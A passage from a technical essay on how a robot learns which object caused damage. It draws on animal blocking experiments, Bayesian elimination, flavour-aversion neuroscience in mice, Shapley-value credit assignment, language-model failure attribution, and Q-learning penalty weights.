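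Researchers disagree about whether animals reliably show blocking. Maes, Boddez and colleagues, in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016), reported 15 experiments on rats and mice, none of which found a significant effect. The combined data were almost eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. One experiment closely copied a published study and had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size reported there.

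Maes and colleagues also criticized Kamin's comparison group for having received fewer shocks in total, since rats can get used to shocks. Kamin had partly dealt with this objection by testing another group, which received the same 24 shocks in the opposite order, with the noise and light together first. Its ratio for the light was 0.25, a smaller but still significant difference from the blocked group.

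In a commentary, Soto argued that blocking failed to replicate because the experiments used two signals of the same kind, such as two sounds. According to *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, a reply from the original team, this explanation applies to only 10 of the 15 experiments.

Researchers also disagree about what happens in an animal that does show blocking. *Blocking as a retrieval failure* (1982) found that reminders could bring out fear of a blocked light, which suggests that the animals had learned about the light but failed to recall it.

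A robot that uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule will show blocking whether or not rats do. But the doubts about blocking in rats give its builder less reason to treat it as a proven feature of animal learning that is worth copying. If the robot logged every object present at each burn, it could later reconsider which one caused the burn.

### Ruling objects out

A robot can identify the object that harmed it by elimination, using Bayes' rule. The rule adjusts the probability of each explanation according to how well that explanation predicted what happened next.

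Start again with the joint burn from A, B and C, and assume that exactly one of them is harmful. With nothing to separate them, each has a probability of 1/3. The robot then touches A alone and comes to no harm. If the harmful object always burns, A is in the clear, and B and C rise to 1/2 each. If it burns only half the time, A might have been harmless by luck:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{\frac13 \times \frac12}{\frac13 \times \frac12 + \frac13 \times 1 + \frac13 \times 1} = 0.2$$

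B and C rise to 0.4 each. Further harmless touches bring A down to 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03, but never to 0.

The robot may not need to be certain that A is harmless before handling it again. Before the test, touching A had an expected loss of 1/3 × 1/2 × 35 = 5.8, which is more than the benefit of 5. Now that the probability that A is harmful is 0.2, the expected loss is 3.5, so handling A is worthwhile again, although a robot with little health left might need more evidence.

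The Rescorla-Wagner rule draws a different conclusion from the same events:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner, rate 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Elimination, harm certain | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Elimination, harm half the time | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first row gives predicted harm and the other two give probabilities, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The important difference is in what happens to B and C when A is cleared. The Rescorla-Wagner rule changes values only for objects that are present, so the values for B and C stay the same. Elimination makes B and C more suspect, even though the robot hasn't touched them again.

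*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a Kalman filter, which tracks how uncertain each value is and how the uncertainties are linked. In the simplest case, with no noise in the outcomes, one joint burn from B and C gives each a value of 0.5. The filter also records that the two values must add up to 1. If the robot then touches B safely, B's value falls to 0 and C's rises to 1. With noisy outcomes, the values move in the same directions but less far.

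Experiments have given mixed results on whether animals revise their beliefs about one signal after learning that another is harmless. Gershman cites studies in which animals responded more to a signal after learning that the one that had blocked or overshadowed it was now harmless. But in Kamin's experiments, where rats' fear of a noise had blocked them from learning to fear a light, the light stayed blocked even after the rats lost their fear of the noise.

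Elimination depends on the assumption that exactly one object is harmful. Suppose instead that each object has a 1 in 10 chance of being hot, regardless of the others, and that hot objects always burn. After the joint burn, each has a 0.37 probability of being hot. If a test then shows that A is hot, that fully explains the burn, so the probabilities for B and C return to 0.1. If only one object could be hot, they would drop to 0. Likewise, finding a known danger beside D, the blocked object in the previous example, is no evidence that D is either harmful or safe.

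### Testing one object gently

If bowl B always sits on plate C, every grasp touches both, so more burns can't show which one caused the harm. After a hundred burns, the Rescorla-Wagner values would still be 0.5 each, and each object's probability of being the cause would still be 1/2. The robot needs to touch one without the other, just as Kamin had to switch on the light alone to find out what the rats had learned about it.

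If a robot with 65 health tests an object with a full grasp, another burn would leave it with 30. A brief fingertip touch is safer. With DamageSim's limit of 40 degrees, the robot loses only 2 points if it breaks off the touch at 42 after one step above the limit. If it stops at 39, it loses nothing, and the rise from room temperature is already enough to identify the plate.

If only one of three suspected objects is hot, the robot needs at most two reliable tests to find it. If A and B stay cool, the hot object must be C. Avoiding all three would lose the robot 10 points in benefits every round, so even a test that loses 2 points is immediately worthwhile.

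A gentle test gives weaker evidence, however, because the contact may be too short to warm the finger. If half of all gentle touches on a hot object register nothing, one touch that registers nothing leaves the probability for A at 0.2, as in the earlier calculation. The robot can repeat the touch or make it slightly longer. It should also begin with the object whose result would change its behaviour most, rather than a bowl it has no reason to pick up.

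Gentle tests work only when mild contact gives some sign of what stronger contact would do. OopsieVerse's wineglass takes no damage below a load of 15 and breaks completely at 16, so a robot that squeezes it at 14 gets no warning that slightly more force would break it. The frayed cable can't be tested gently at all, because even a light first touch destroys the robot.

### Matching the kind of harm to the object

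The kind of damage can make some objects more suspect than others before the agent tests any of them. A burn points to the stove, and a short circuit points to the wet sponge.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 that rats make distinctions like this. Their rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. Some rats then received foot shocks, while others became ill from radiation or an injection of lithium. The researchers later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and shocked rats did the reverse. The team later repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets. Shock made rats avoid the size, and illness made them avoid the taste.

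The reversal rules out the explanation that taste is just more noticeable, because taste would then have been the stronger cue in both groups. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, in its usual form, can't produce the reversal either. *How common is a common error term?* explains that the rule's learning rate is one number for the cue multiplied by another for the harm. If taste has the higher number, rats should learn about it faster whatever the harm. To match the rats' behavior, the rule needs a separate rate for each pairing of cue and harm.

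Martin Seligman attributed such findings to preparedness, the idea that evolution has made some associations easier to learn than others. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) reviews the two other explanations critics offered for the rats' behaviour.

One alternative explanation was that harm temporarily changes what an animal reacts to, whatever it has learned. The original study had no control groups that could rule this out. Miller and Domjan confirmed that illness made rats warier of a new taste and shock made them warier of new lights and sounds, but the effect of shock was gone within 5 minutes and the effect of illness within 6 hours. They then paired a light or a taste once with either shock or illness, and gave the rats the other harm a day later, so that all of these rats had experienced both. Four days after that, the rats almost completely avoided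 the light if it had come before shock and the taste if it had come before illness. The other two pairings produced no sign of learning.

The second explanation was experience, since an adult rat has had many chances to learn that food can make it ill. Gemberling and Domjan therefore tested rat pups one day after birth, using a taste and the feel of a cardboard floor. Illness made the pups avoid the taste but not the cardboard, and shock did the opposite. This makes an inborn bias the more likely explanation, at least in rats. Domjan, whose laboratory did much of this work, counts fewer than a dozen studies of the full effect.

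Seligman also applied preparedness to human phobias, such as fears of snakes and spiders, where the evidence is weaker. Early experiments found that fears of snake pictures faded more slowly than fears of flower pictures, but later ones did not consistently replicate this result. Graham Davey proposed that people's expectations about what is dangerous could explain the difference without an inherited bias.

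A learner biased towards likely causes can still blame the wrong object. *Classical Conditioning* retells Seligman's story of eating filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and becoming ill that night. Flu had caused the illness, but he could no longer stand the sauce. He did not come to dislike the restaurant or the other guests, although a guest was more likely than the sauce to have given him flu. The reason familiar foods tend not to be blamed is part of the problem of delayed harm.

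A builder can give the robot a similar bias through its starting probabilities. After a burn, these might be 0.8 for a metal plate and 0.1 for each of two plastic bowls. If the harmful object burns the robot on every touch, and the robot then touches the plate safely, the probability for each bowl still rises to 0.5. The bias therefore matters little when a reliable test is available. It is a bigger problem if the robot never tests anything, or if the builder sets a probability to 0, because no later evidence can raise a probability of 0.

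### Harm that needs two conditions

So far, C has been hot all the time. A real hot plate burns only when someone has switched it on, so the cause is a conjunction of two conditions, the plate and the power. Suppose an indicator lamp shows when the plate is on. The robot practises equally often in four situations, with a mug as the safe object:

| Situation | Actual burn | Best prediction from adding separate values |
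|---|---|---|
| Plate, lamp on | 1 | 0.75 |
| Plate, lamp off | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mug, lamp on | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mug, lamp off | 0 | −0.25 |

No set of separate values for the plate, the mug and the lamp can predict all four cases correctly. The lamp's value would have to be 0 because the mug is safe with the lamp on or off, but it would also have to be 1 because the plate burns only with the lamp on. With a small learning rate, the Rescorla-Wagner rule settles near the compromise in the last column. A prediction of 0.25 means a loss of 8.75 points, which outweighs the benefit of 5. The robot would avoid the hot plate, but it would also avoid the cold plate, and the mug whenever the lamp is on.

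The usual remedy is to treat "plate with lamp on" as a separate cue, which can have a value of 1 while the plate, the mug and the lamp all stay at 0. But ten objects and conditions form 45 pairs and 120 triples, too many for a robot that can survive only two burns to try. A builder who knows that appliances have switches can supply the useful pairs in advance.

If no lamp shows whether the plate is on, the robot has to infer it. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule with latent states, hidden conditions that the learner works out from experience. For the plate, these could be "on" and "off". The model still reproduces blocking.

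A hidden switch also makes test touches less informative. A plate that is on half the time looks like an object that burns at random half the time, so four harmless touches seem to lower the probability that it caused the burn to 0.03. That figure assumes that each touch is an independent chance of being burned. If the robot makes all four within a minute while the plate is off, they count as a single test, and the probability should fall only to 0.2. The robot should spread its tests over the day, or test the plate under the conditions in which the burn happened.

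## Linking damage to an earlier cause and telling cause from chance

The objects so far have done harm at the moment of contact, but some harm arrives later. Suppose object D is a bottle of drain cleaner with a leaky cap. The robot handles it at 10:00 and gets a few drops on its wrist, which slowly eat through a rubber seal. At 10:30, while the robot is picking up A, the wrist jams and its health falls from 100 to 65. If the robot considers only what it is touching at that moment, it will blame A, which is harmless. It also has to consider that no object may have caused the damage, because seals wear out by themselves.

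### How far back an eligibility trace reaches

RL agents usually learn from delayed outcomes by temporal-difference (TD) learning. For a step from situation *s* to situation *s′* that brings a reward *r*, the prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, each step of delay takes off 1%.

The first time the wrist jams, the error changes only the value of the situation just before the jam. In the next episode the change moves back one more step, because the robot now passes through a situation with a low value. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, prove that if the only reward comes at the end, it takes about as many episodes as there are steps for the blame to reach the start. At one step a second, the robot would have to ruin about 1,800 seals. The blame also moves back only if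 the situations in between look different after the robot has touched D. If the robot is wiping the table at 10:15, as it does every morning, the value of "wiping the table" averages good mornings with bad ones, and the blame moves no further back.

An eligibility trace shortens the process. It is a fading record of recent states and actions that lets a later outcome change their values directly. Each visit to a situation adds 1 to its trace *e*, and every trace then shrinks by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is the trace decay. When an error occurs, the agent corrects all its recent situations at once, each in proportion to its trace:

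$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \text{rate} \times \delta \times e(s)$$

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a trace keeps 0.891 of its strength at each step. The last column below shows how much a loss of 35 changes the value of handling D at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps between D and the damage | Weight left | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 0.32 | −1.1 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | −0.00003 |
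| 1,800 (half an hour) | 6 × 10⁻⁹¹ | effectively 0 |

Picking up A, which happened at the moment of the jam, gets the full −3.5.

The builder could make the trace fade more slowly. To keep half its weight after 1,800 steps, the trace would have to retain 0.9996 of its strength at each step. But everything else the robot did in that half hour would also keep at least half its weight, so the robot would become wary of the sponge, the tap and the table. Counting events instead of seconds works better. If the trace fades once per object and the robot handles 20 objects after D, D keeps a weight of 0.1. However, all 20 later objects still get more blame than D, because a trace gives more weight to more recent objects, which is the wrong order for slow-acting harm.

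### How mice connect an illness with an earlier drink

Animals can learn across much longer gaps. People, rodents and other animals may avoid a new food after it has made them ill once, even if the illness began several hours after the meal, an effect called conditioned flavour aversion. Garcia and Koelling found that rats associate illness more with tastes than with lights and noises, but this bias doesn't identify which taste from the past few hours caused the illness.

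Novelty helps to narrow down the possible causes. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid. Some mice had never tasted it, while others had drunk it on each of the previous four days without ill effects. Thirty minutes after the drink, the researchers injected the mice with lithium chloride, which makes them feel ill. When offered Kool-Aid and water two days later, the mice for which the flavour had been new strongly avoided it. Those that already knew the flavour still preferred it to water, although they had also become ill after drinking it.

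The drink was over long before the illness began, so the brain had to connect the two somehow. The team considered three hypotheses:

1. Neurons that respond to the flavour keep firing until the illness arrives.
2. These neurons go quiet, and the illness signal reactivates them.
3. The illness activates a separate group of neurons, which join the brain's representation of the flavour later, as the memory settles.

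Persistent firing would work much like an eligibility trace. Reactivation would be closer to looking something up.

The researchers mapped activity across the whole brain to find out where to record. A network of regions in the amygdala responded more when the flavour was new, whether during the drink, the illness or the later test. The researchers then implanted probes in one of these regions, the central amygdala, and followed an average of 138 neurons per mouse. Each mouse drank Kool-Aid from one port and water from another, then moved to a different box so that the original surroundings couldn't explain any later activity. After 30 minutes, the researchers made some mice ill with lithium chloride. In others, they used light to switch on CGRP neurons, hindbrain cells that signal malaise.

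The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded neurons, compared with 11% for water and, in a separate experiment, 17% for a familiar flavour. Almost all the neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, which is evidence against persistent firing. When the malaise signal came, the flavour neurons fired again, while the water neurons barely reacted. Each burst of light produced a matching burst of activity, so a slow change in the mouse's general state can't explain the effect. The researchers also trained a decoder to tell from the pattern of activity whether a mouse was drinking Kool-Aid or water. During the malaise signal, the decoder reliably detected Kool-Aid and rarely detected water.

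In the later test, the flavour neurons that had reacted most to the malaise signal responded more strongly to the flavour than before. If the illness had recruited new neurons, the team would have expected a similar relationship among the other neurons, but it found none. The recordings therefore support reactivation over recruitment.

The researchers also changed parts of the circuit to see what caused what:

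- **Switching on the CGRP neurons** 30 minutes after the drink produced an aversion without any lithium chloride, but only to a new flavour. For a new flavour, switching on just their connections to the central amygdala was enough.
- **Silencing those connections** during real illness weakened the learning but didn't abolish it, so other pathways must contribute.
- **Destroying the CGRP neurons** impaired the learning, and illness no longer favoured the flavour neurons.
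- **Activating the lateral septum**, a region that responds most to familiar flavours, while mice drank a new one prevented them from learning to avoid it.

These results establish that the CGRP signal drives both the reactivation and much of the learning. The evidence that the learning depends on the reactivation is a correlation between a neuron's reactivation and its later response. The manipulations of the CGRP neurons didn't test this dependence separately, because each one changed the malaise signal as a whole.

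Reactivation may also need its own trace. A new flavour raised the activity of the enzyme PKA in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, while a familiar one had little effect. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the enzyme's longer-lasting effects could tag the flavour neurons, so that a later malaise signal reaches them specifically. Unlike a TD trace, this tag would mark only new flavours. It is unclear how the brain would choose between several new flavours from the same meal.

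Some unpleasant signals don't teach avoidance after a delay. In *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026) stimulated neurons in the median raphe, a midbrain region, in male mice. Mice stimulated while eating high-fat food ate less of it the next day, but stimulation 30 minutes before or after the meal had no effect. Perhaps only some signals can reactivate an earlier flavour, but the two studies also used different foods and stimulation schedules, which could explain the different results.

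### Retrieving the suspects when harm arrives

A robot can use retrieval whether or not mice depend on it. With an episodic memory, it can store each contact once, at full strength, and search the memory only when its health falls, whereas an agent that relies on traces has to keep the trace of every past action strong in case harm follows. The memory can be small, because half an hour of contacts is very little data.

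When the wrist jams, the robot looks up everything it touched within the time that this kind of damage can take to appear. For a burn, that might be the last few seconds. For a corroded seal, it could be several hours. Suppose the search returns A, B and D. The robot has handled A and B ten times each without trouble, and D is new. If exactly one of them is harmful and a harmful object ruins a seal half the time, the chance that it would have spared the robot ten times in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. By Bayes' rule, the probability that D is to blame is

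$$P(\text{D}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.001 + 0.001} \approx 0.998$$

This calculation expresses the novelty effect and gives a good reason not to blame familiar foods. But if B's contents went bad yesterday, its clean record will still make the robot less likely to blame it, much as four safe drinks made the Kool-Aid less likely to be blamed. The robot also shouldn't count a contact as harmless until enough time has passed for the damage to show.

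The calculation assumes that one of the objects ruined the seal. Suppose instead that 1 in 50 new objects can ruin a seal, again half the time, and that an ageing seal has a 1 in 100 chance of failing from wear that morning. The chance that D is harmful and ruined the seal is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, the same as the chance of failure from wear. D is by far the most likely cause among the objects, but there is an even chance that no object caused the failure. To find out whether D was the cause, the robot would need to know what would have happened that morning if it had left D alone.

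### Skill, luck and replayed episodes

RL researchers first worked on the delay between cause and damage. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a network to predict an episode's total reward from the steps so far, and credits each step with the change it makes to that prediction. If the predicted total drops by 35 when the robot picks up D, that step immediately receives a credit of −35. Hindsight credit assignment (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) compares an action's probability given the later outcome with the agent's usual probability of choosing it. If the robot handles D on half of all mornings but on 90% of those that end with a jammed wrist, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which suggests that D may have contributed to the jam.

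Li and colleagues argue that both approaches can confuse the effects of an agent's actions with luck. They illustrate this with a small game in which the first move leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last move decides whether it gets 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a coin flip decides, regardless of that move. If an agent wins once on each branch, its last move on the luck branch deserves no credit, and its first move deserves more credit when it led to the skill branch. None of the earlier methods they tested assigned credit correctly in both cases.

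Their own method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the *T* actions in an episode. The method replays the episode with a set **Z** of actions replaced by default ones, and measures the difference from what really happened:

$$f(\mathbf{Z}) = Y_{\text{actual}} - Y_{\text{replay}}$$

The credit for action *t* is then

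$$\phi_t = \sum_{\mathbf{Z} \not\ni t} \frac{|\mathbf{Z}|!\,(T-|\mathbf{Z}|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(\mathbf{Z} \cup \{t\}) - f(\mathbf{Z})\big]$$

In words, this is the change in *f* when action *t* is replaced, averaged over every order in which the actions could be replaced one at a time.

In an example episode, the kitchen robot turns a knob, which switches on hot plate C, and later touches the plate, with an outcome of −30. The default actions are to leave the knob alone and to walk past the plate. If the plate had been cold, the robot would still have touched it, for the usual benefit of 5.

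| Replay | Outcome | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | −30 | 0 |
| Leaves the knob alone, touches the plate | 5 | −35 |
| Turns the knob, walks past | 0 | −30 |
| Leaves the knob alone, walks past | 0 | −30 |

With two actions there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of ½:

$$\phi_{\text{knob}} = \tfrac12(-35 - 0) + \tfrac12(-30 + 30) = -17.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{touch}} = \tfrac12(-30 - 0) + \tfrac12(-30 + 35) = -12.5$$

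The two shares add up to −30, the whole difference between the real episode and the one with both defaults. Turning the knob gets the larger share of the blame because touching the plate would have been worthwhile otherwise. Turning it an hour earlier would get the same share, provided the builder doesn't discount for time.

The split depends on the defaults. If the default at the plate is also to touch it, replacing the touch changes nothing, so the touch gets 0. The knob gets −35, because the morning is now compared with one that would have earned 5. During training, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the default, so an action gets credit only for differing from what the agent usually does. In a grid world where an agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door, credit was almost even across all the steps when the default was to move at random. When the default was an agent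 that knew the way but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit.

Replays also help separate an action's effect from chance. Suppose a coin flip adds 100 or 0 to the score and the agent's action adds 1. Two separate episodes may differ by 100 because of the coin alone. A replay that keeps the same coin flip shows a difference of exactly 1. The method reuses recorded chance events as long as the replay matches the original episode, and draws new ones once the two diverge. This relies on chance events at different steps being independent, which they would not be if, for example, one faulty power supply disturbed the robot all morning.

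An episode of 100 actions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of replacements, so the researchers sample a few and use each to update the estimates for all the actions. They then combined the credits with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and tested the result in three small artificial worlds:

- **Skill or luck, 100 steps.** Several older methods did as well or better when rewards were free of noise. With moderate noise added to every reward, the new method beat all of them, while ordinary PPO failed.
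- **One decisive action.** Only the first of 100 actions mattered, and heavy noise hid its effect. The new method learned the right action in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE, an older algorithm, and 5% for PPO.
- **A combination lock.** The agent had to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row while a shortcut offered about half the final reward. Every method started with one recorded success. By 15 steps all the older methods had collapsed, and only the new one kept working, though it too got worse on the longest locks. It also needed a memory that replayed the most important stretches of past episodes.

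The advantage is smaller than these results suggest if simulation takes a lot of computation. On the lock, the agent needed fewer episodes than the other agents, but it ran 16 replays per episode, so it didn't need less simulation overall. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on standard video-game or simulated-robot benchmarks.

The main obstacle for the kitchen robot is that the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Nobody can return a real kitchen to its state at 10:00, and a simulator helps only if it models how drain cleaner affects rubber.

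### What a log can't settle

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language-model agents, Zhang (2026) explains that if an experimenter can restore the situation before an action and try an alternative under the same conditions, the average difference in outcome measures the action's effect. A log of what happened may not be enough to tell even whether the action helped or hurt.

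To adapt Zhang's proof to the kitchen, suppose the robot wears a glove on exactly those days when a hidden switch is on, and never comes to harm. Perhaps the switch makes the worktop dangerous and the glove protects the robot. Or perhaps the glove would catch in a drawer on any other day, and the switch only prevents that. The logs would be identical in either case. As with the bowl that always sat on plate C, only a change in behaviour can show which explanation is right, such as leaving the glove off once or wearing it on a different day.

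### Asking a language model which step was at fault

Many recent methods ask a language model to read the log of a failed episode and name the step that went wrong, without replaying the episode. Researchers developed most of these methods for software agents that search the web, shop or call other programs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to be named as the earliest one whose error ultimately caused the failure.

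The step that caused a failure is often not the step where the failure shows. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, used it wrongly to compare two rankings at step 16, and gave a wrong count at step 19. A model acting as judge maps how errors lead to one another, then considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at each point and whether that would have led to success. It blamed step 16, as the human-provided answer did. This resembles a Shapley replay, except that the model imagines the alternative instead of running it.

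*Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECHO, a training method that separates new errors from the consequences of earlier ones. In the paper's example, a shopping agent must buy a particular item with a gift card. The last column gives a kitchen equivalent, in which the robot needs cooking oil.

| Shopping agent | Judgement | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the wrong item | New error | Takes the drain cleaner, with its label in view |
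| Checks that item's stock | Inherited consequence | Carries it to the stove, label facing away |
| Keeps using it after the mismatch becomes visible | Missed correction | Sees the label again and starts to pour |
| Switches to the right item | Successful correction | Puts it back and fetches the oil |
| Pays by credit card | New error | Leaves the oil uncapped |

The judge first reads the whole log to find suspicious steps. It then assesses each one using only what the agent could see at the time, so that it doesn't blame the agent for not knowing what would happen later. Consequences inherited from an earlier error get no separate penalty. The original error and the missed correction split the penalty for the damage they both contributed to, so that it isn't counted twice. An agent that repairs its own mistake recovers at most half of the penalty, since a larger reward might teach it to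 make mistakes in order to fix them.

On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent trained with ECHO scored 9.5 percentage points higher than one trained only on whether it succeeded. A simpler method, which penalized the first error in each episode, achieved most of that gain and scored 2.8 points below ECHO. ECHO's rule of judging only from what was visible made more difference than any of its other components.

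The equal split is a convention. Diao and colleagues point out that one failed episode with two errors can't show whether either error alone would have caused the failure or whether both were needed. In the example of the knob and the plate, the replays supplied this information.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe FAULT, the method closest to a household robot's situation, in *My FAULT*. They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away. After each attempt, the agent diagnoses its own errors and quotes the step it blames for each one. A program discards claims whose quotations don't match. The method then estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and spreads a limited penalty over the blamed steps in proportion to that harm.

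Using diagnoses of errors to assign blame lets the agent learn even when every attempt at a task fails, because the attempts usually contain different errors. The agent completed 91% of tasks it hadn't seen in training, compared with 81% for an otherwise similar method that started from the same model but didn't use diagnoses this way.

Despite that success rate, the diagnoses were often inaccurate. Before RL began, the agent located the main error to within two steps only 48% of the time, below the 60% criterion that Zhu and colleagues had set. They later compared the step that FAULT penalized most with the step that a separate language model labeled decisive. The two were the same in 82 of 300 failed attempts, compared with 21 for the rival method and about 10 expected from choosing randomly among 30 steps.

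Even this measures only agreement between models, because neither people nor replays had checked the separate model's answers. When that model relabelled 48 attempts, it came within one step of its first answer 75% of the time. Checking quotations doesn't solve the problem either, because an accurate quotation can come from a sensible step.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also warns that language-model judges can be unreliable over long episodes and that even human labels are often ambiguous. Zhang treats judges' verdicts as proxies for causal credit unless someone has calibrated them against real interventions. As a partial precaution, ECHO ignores any category of judgement unless human checks show that its error rate is below 10%.

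Assigning blame this roughly can still improve training, where errors partly average out over thousands of episodes. A robot that has jammed its wrist once doesn't have that much data. If its log includes contacts and sensor readings as well as actions, it could use a judge to narrow down the possible causes, then run a test that doesn't damage the robot. In this case, it could leave a drop from D on a spare seal for half an hour, with an untouched seal beside it for comparison.

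## Learning avoidance by reinforcement learning

Once the robot has traced a burn to object C, it has to change its behaviour enough to leave C alone. Q-learning, one of the simplest RL algorithms, does this with a table that holds one number, Q, for every action in every situation. Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and the best available actions afterwards. After each action, the robot corrects the number:

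$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate.

### How many burns it takes

Suppose the robot decides about each object separately, and the decision affects nothing that happens later. The term for the next situation then drops out. If the robot expects 5 from C, as it got from A and B, and every touch brings −30, the value after *n* touches is

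$$Q_n = -30 + 35\,(1-\alpha)^n$$

| Touches of C | Value at a rate of 0.1 | Value at a rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.65 |
| 2 | −1.65 | 4.30 |
| 15 | −22.8 | 0.10 |
| 16 | −23.5 | −0.20 |

The robot keeps reaching for C while the estimated value of reaching is above 0, the reward for walking past. At a learning rate of 0.1, it stops after two burns, with 30 health left. At 0.01, it needs 16 burns. A third burn destroys a robot, so learning to avoid C at the lower rate would destroy five robots and injure a sixth, even if each robot inherited the value table from the last.

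Much of this slowness comes from the optimistic starting value. If C had started at 0, a single burn would have been enough at either rate. A learning rate of 1 would also fix the problem, but then one touch while the plate was off would put the value back to 5.

Even with a perfect table, a robot that keeps exploring at random will keep getting burned, because its random actions don't depend on what it has learned. A common rule is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one on, say, 10% of steps. If the robot chooses among the five objects 1,000 times, it picks at random about 100 times and touches C in about 20 of them. It loses about 700 points of health from those touches, or about 600 points of reward after counting the benefit of 5 per touch.

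RL is also slow when damage is delayed, which eligibility traces only partly solve, and when the agent has to learn to recognise the object. The robot in the example recognises the plate from the start because its table has an entry for C. A deep RL agent computes its values with a neural network, often from camera images, and must learn from rewards which image patterns matter. All objects share the network's weights, so a large correction after one burn could also change the values of mugs and spoons. Builders therefore make small corrections, so the agent needs many examples.

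When harm is immediate, this combination of small steps and learning to see is probably the main difficulty in deep RL. Berseth (2025) points out in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that finding a good action is different from learning it, because the agent has to compress its experience into a deep model. Exploration becomes the main difficulty when penalties are large enough to drive the agent away from the objects it needs to learn about.

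### Setting the penalty weight

The penalty weight *w*, which multiplies the damage before the software subtracts it from the reward, is an exchange rate between health and reward. So far *w* has been 1. Other weights change both what the robot does with C and how much risk it accepts from an object that burns only sometimes:

| Weight | Reward for touching C | Chance of a 35-point burn at which the robot gives up an object |
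|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | Never |
| 1 | −30 | 14% |
| 10 | −345 | 1.4% |
| 100 | −3,495 | 0.14% |

With a health weight of 0.1, the robot learns exactly how much damage the burn does but keeps touching C, because the builder has given health too little weight. No amount of training corrects this. With a weight of 100, the robot gives up any mug that has a 1-in-700 chance of being scalding. A sensible starting point is to measure damage and task success in the same unit, for example by comparing the cost of a repair with the value of a finished chore. The builder should then track how often the robot completes its tasks as well as how often it gets hurt, since a robot can avoid injury by doing nothing.

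Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, derive a penalty large enough that an accident always scores worse than a safe run. Suppose that after a fatal mistake the agent has *H* steps before the damage occurs. At best it earns the maximum reward on each of those steps and then pays the penalty *c*. A safe agent earns at least the minimum reward forever. Leaving out a term for predicted danger, the accident scores worse if

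$$c > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H (1-\gamma)} - \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Discounting shrinks a late penalty, so the builder has to set a larger one when the damage comes later. With rewards between 0 and 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 5.6 if the damage comes one step after the mistake, 93 after ten steps and 361 after twenty. The formula compares a safe run with one in which an accident is certain, so an agent may still accept a small chance of an accident.

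*ROSARL* (2023) has the agent estimate the penalty during training. The estimate starts at 0, and the agent revises it as it learns and applies it whenever it enters an unsafe state. In one test, an agent crossing a grid with lava lost 0.1 reward for every step, so if the penalty were too small, entering the lava could have reduced its total reward less than a long walk to the goal would.

How the software stores an injury also affects how much the injury counts in learning. Suppose the robot touches C and then earns 10 points by handling D and E. Ignoring the discount, ordinary Q-learning gives the touch a value of −30 + 10 = −20. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) stores each collision as if the run had ended there, even though the robot keeps driving. The touch would then keep its full value of −30, because later rewards would not be added to it.

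Increasing the penalty for contact doesn't always teach an agent to keep its distance from obstacles. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an agent was penalised only 0.2 for each step in contact with a pillar, so cutting through pillars reduced its reward very little. The researchers raised the penalty to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs for each value. Neither reproduced the clearance that the agent learned from a potential field, a reward that depends on its position relative to the obstacles. This makes sense because a contact penalty is zero whether the agent misses by a millimetre or a metre. The researchers tested only those two higher values and suggest that a very large penalty might overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal.

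### Robots too timid to touch anything

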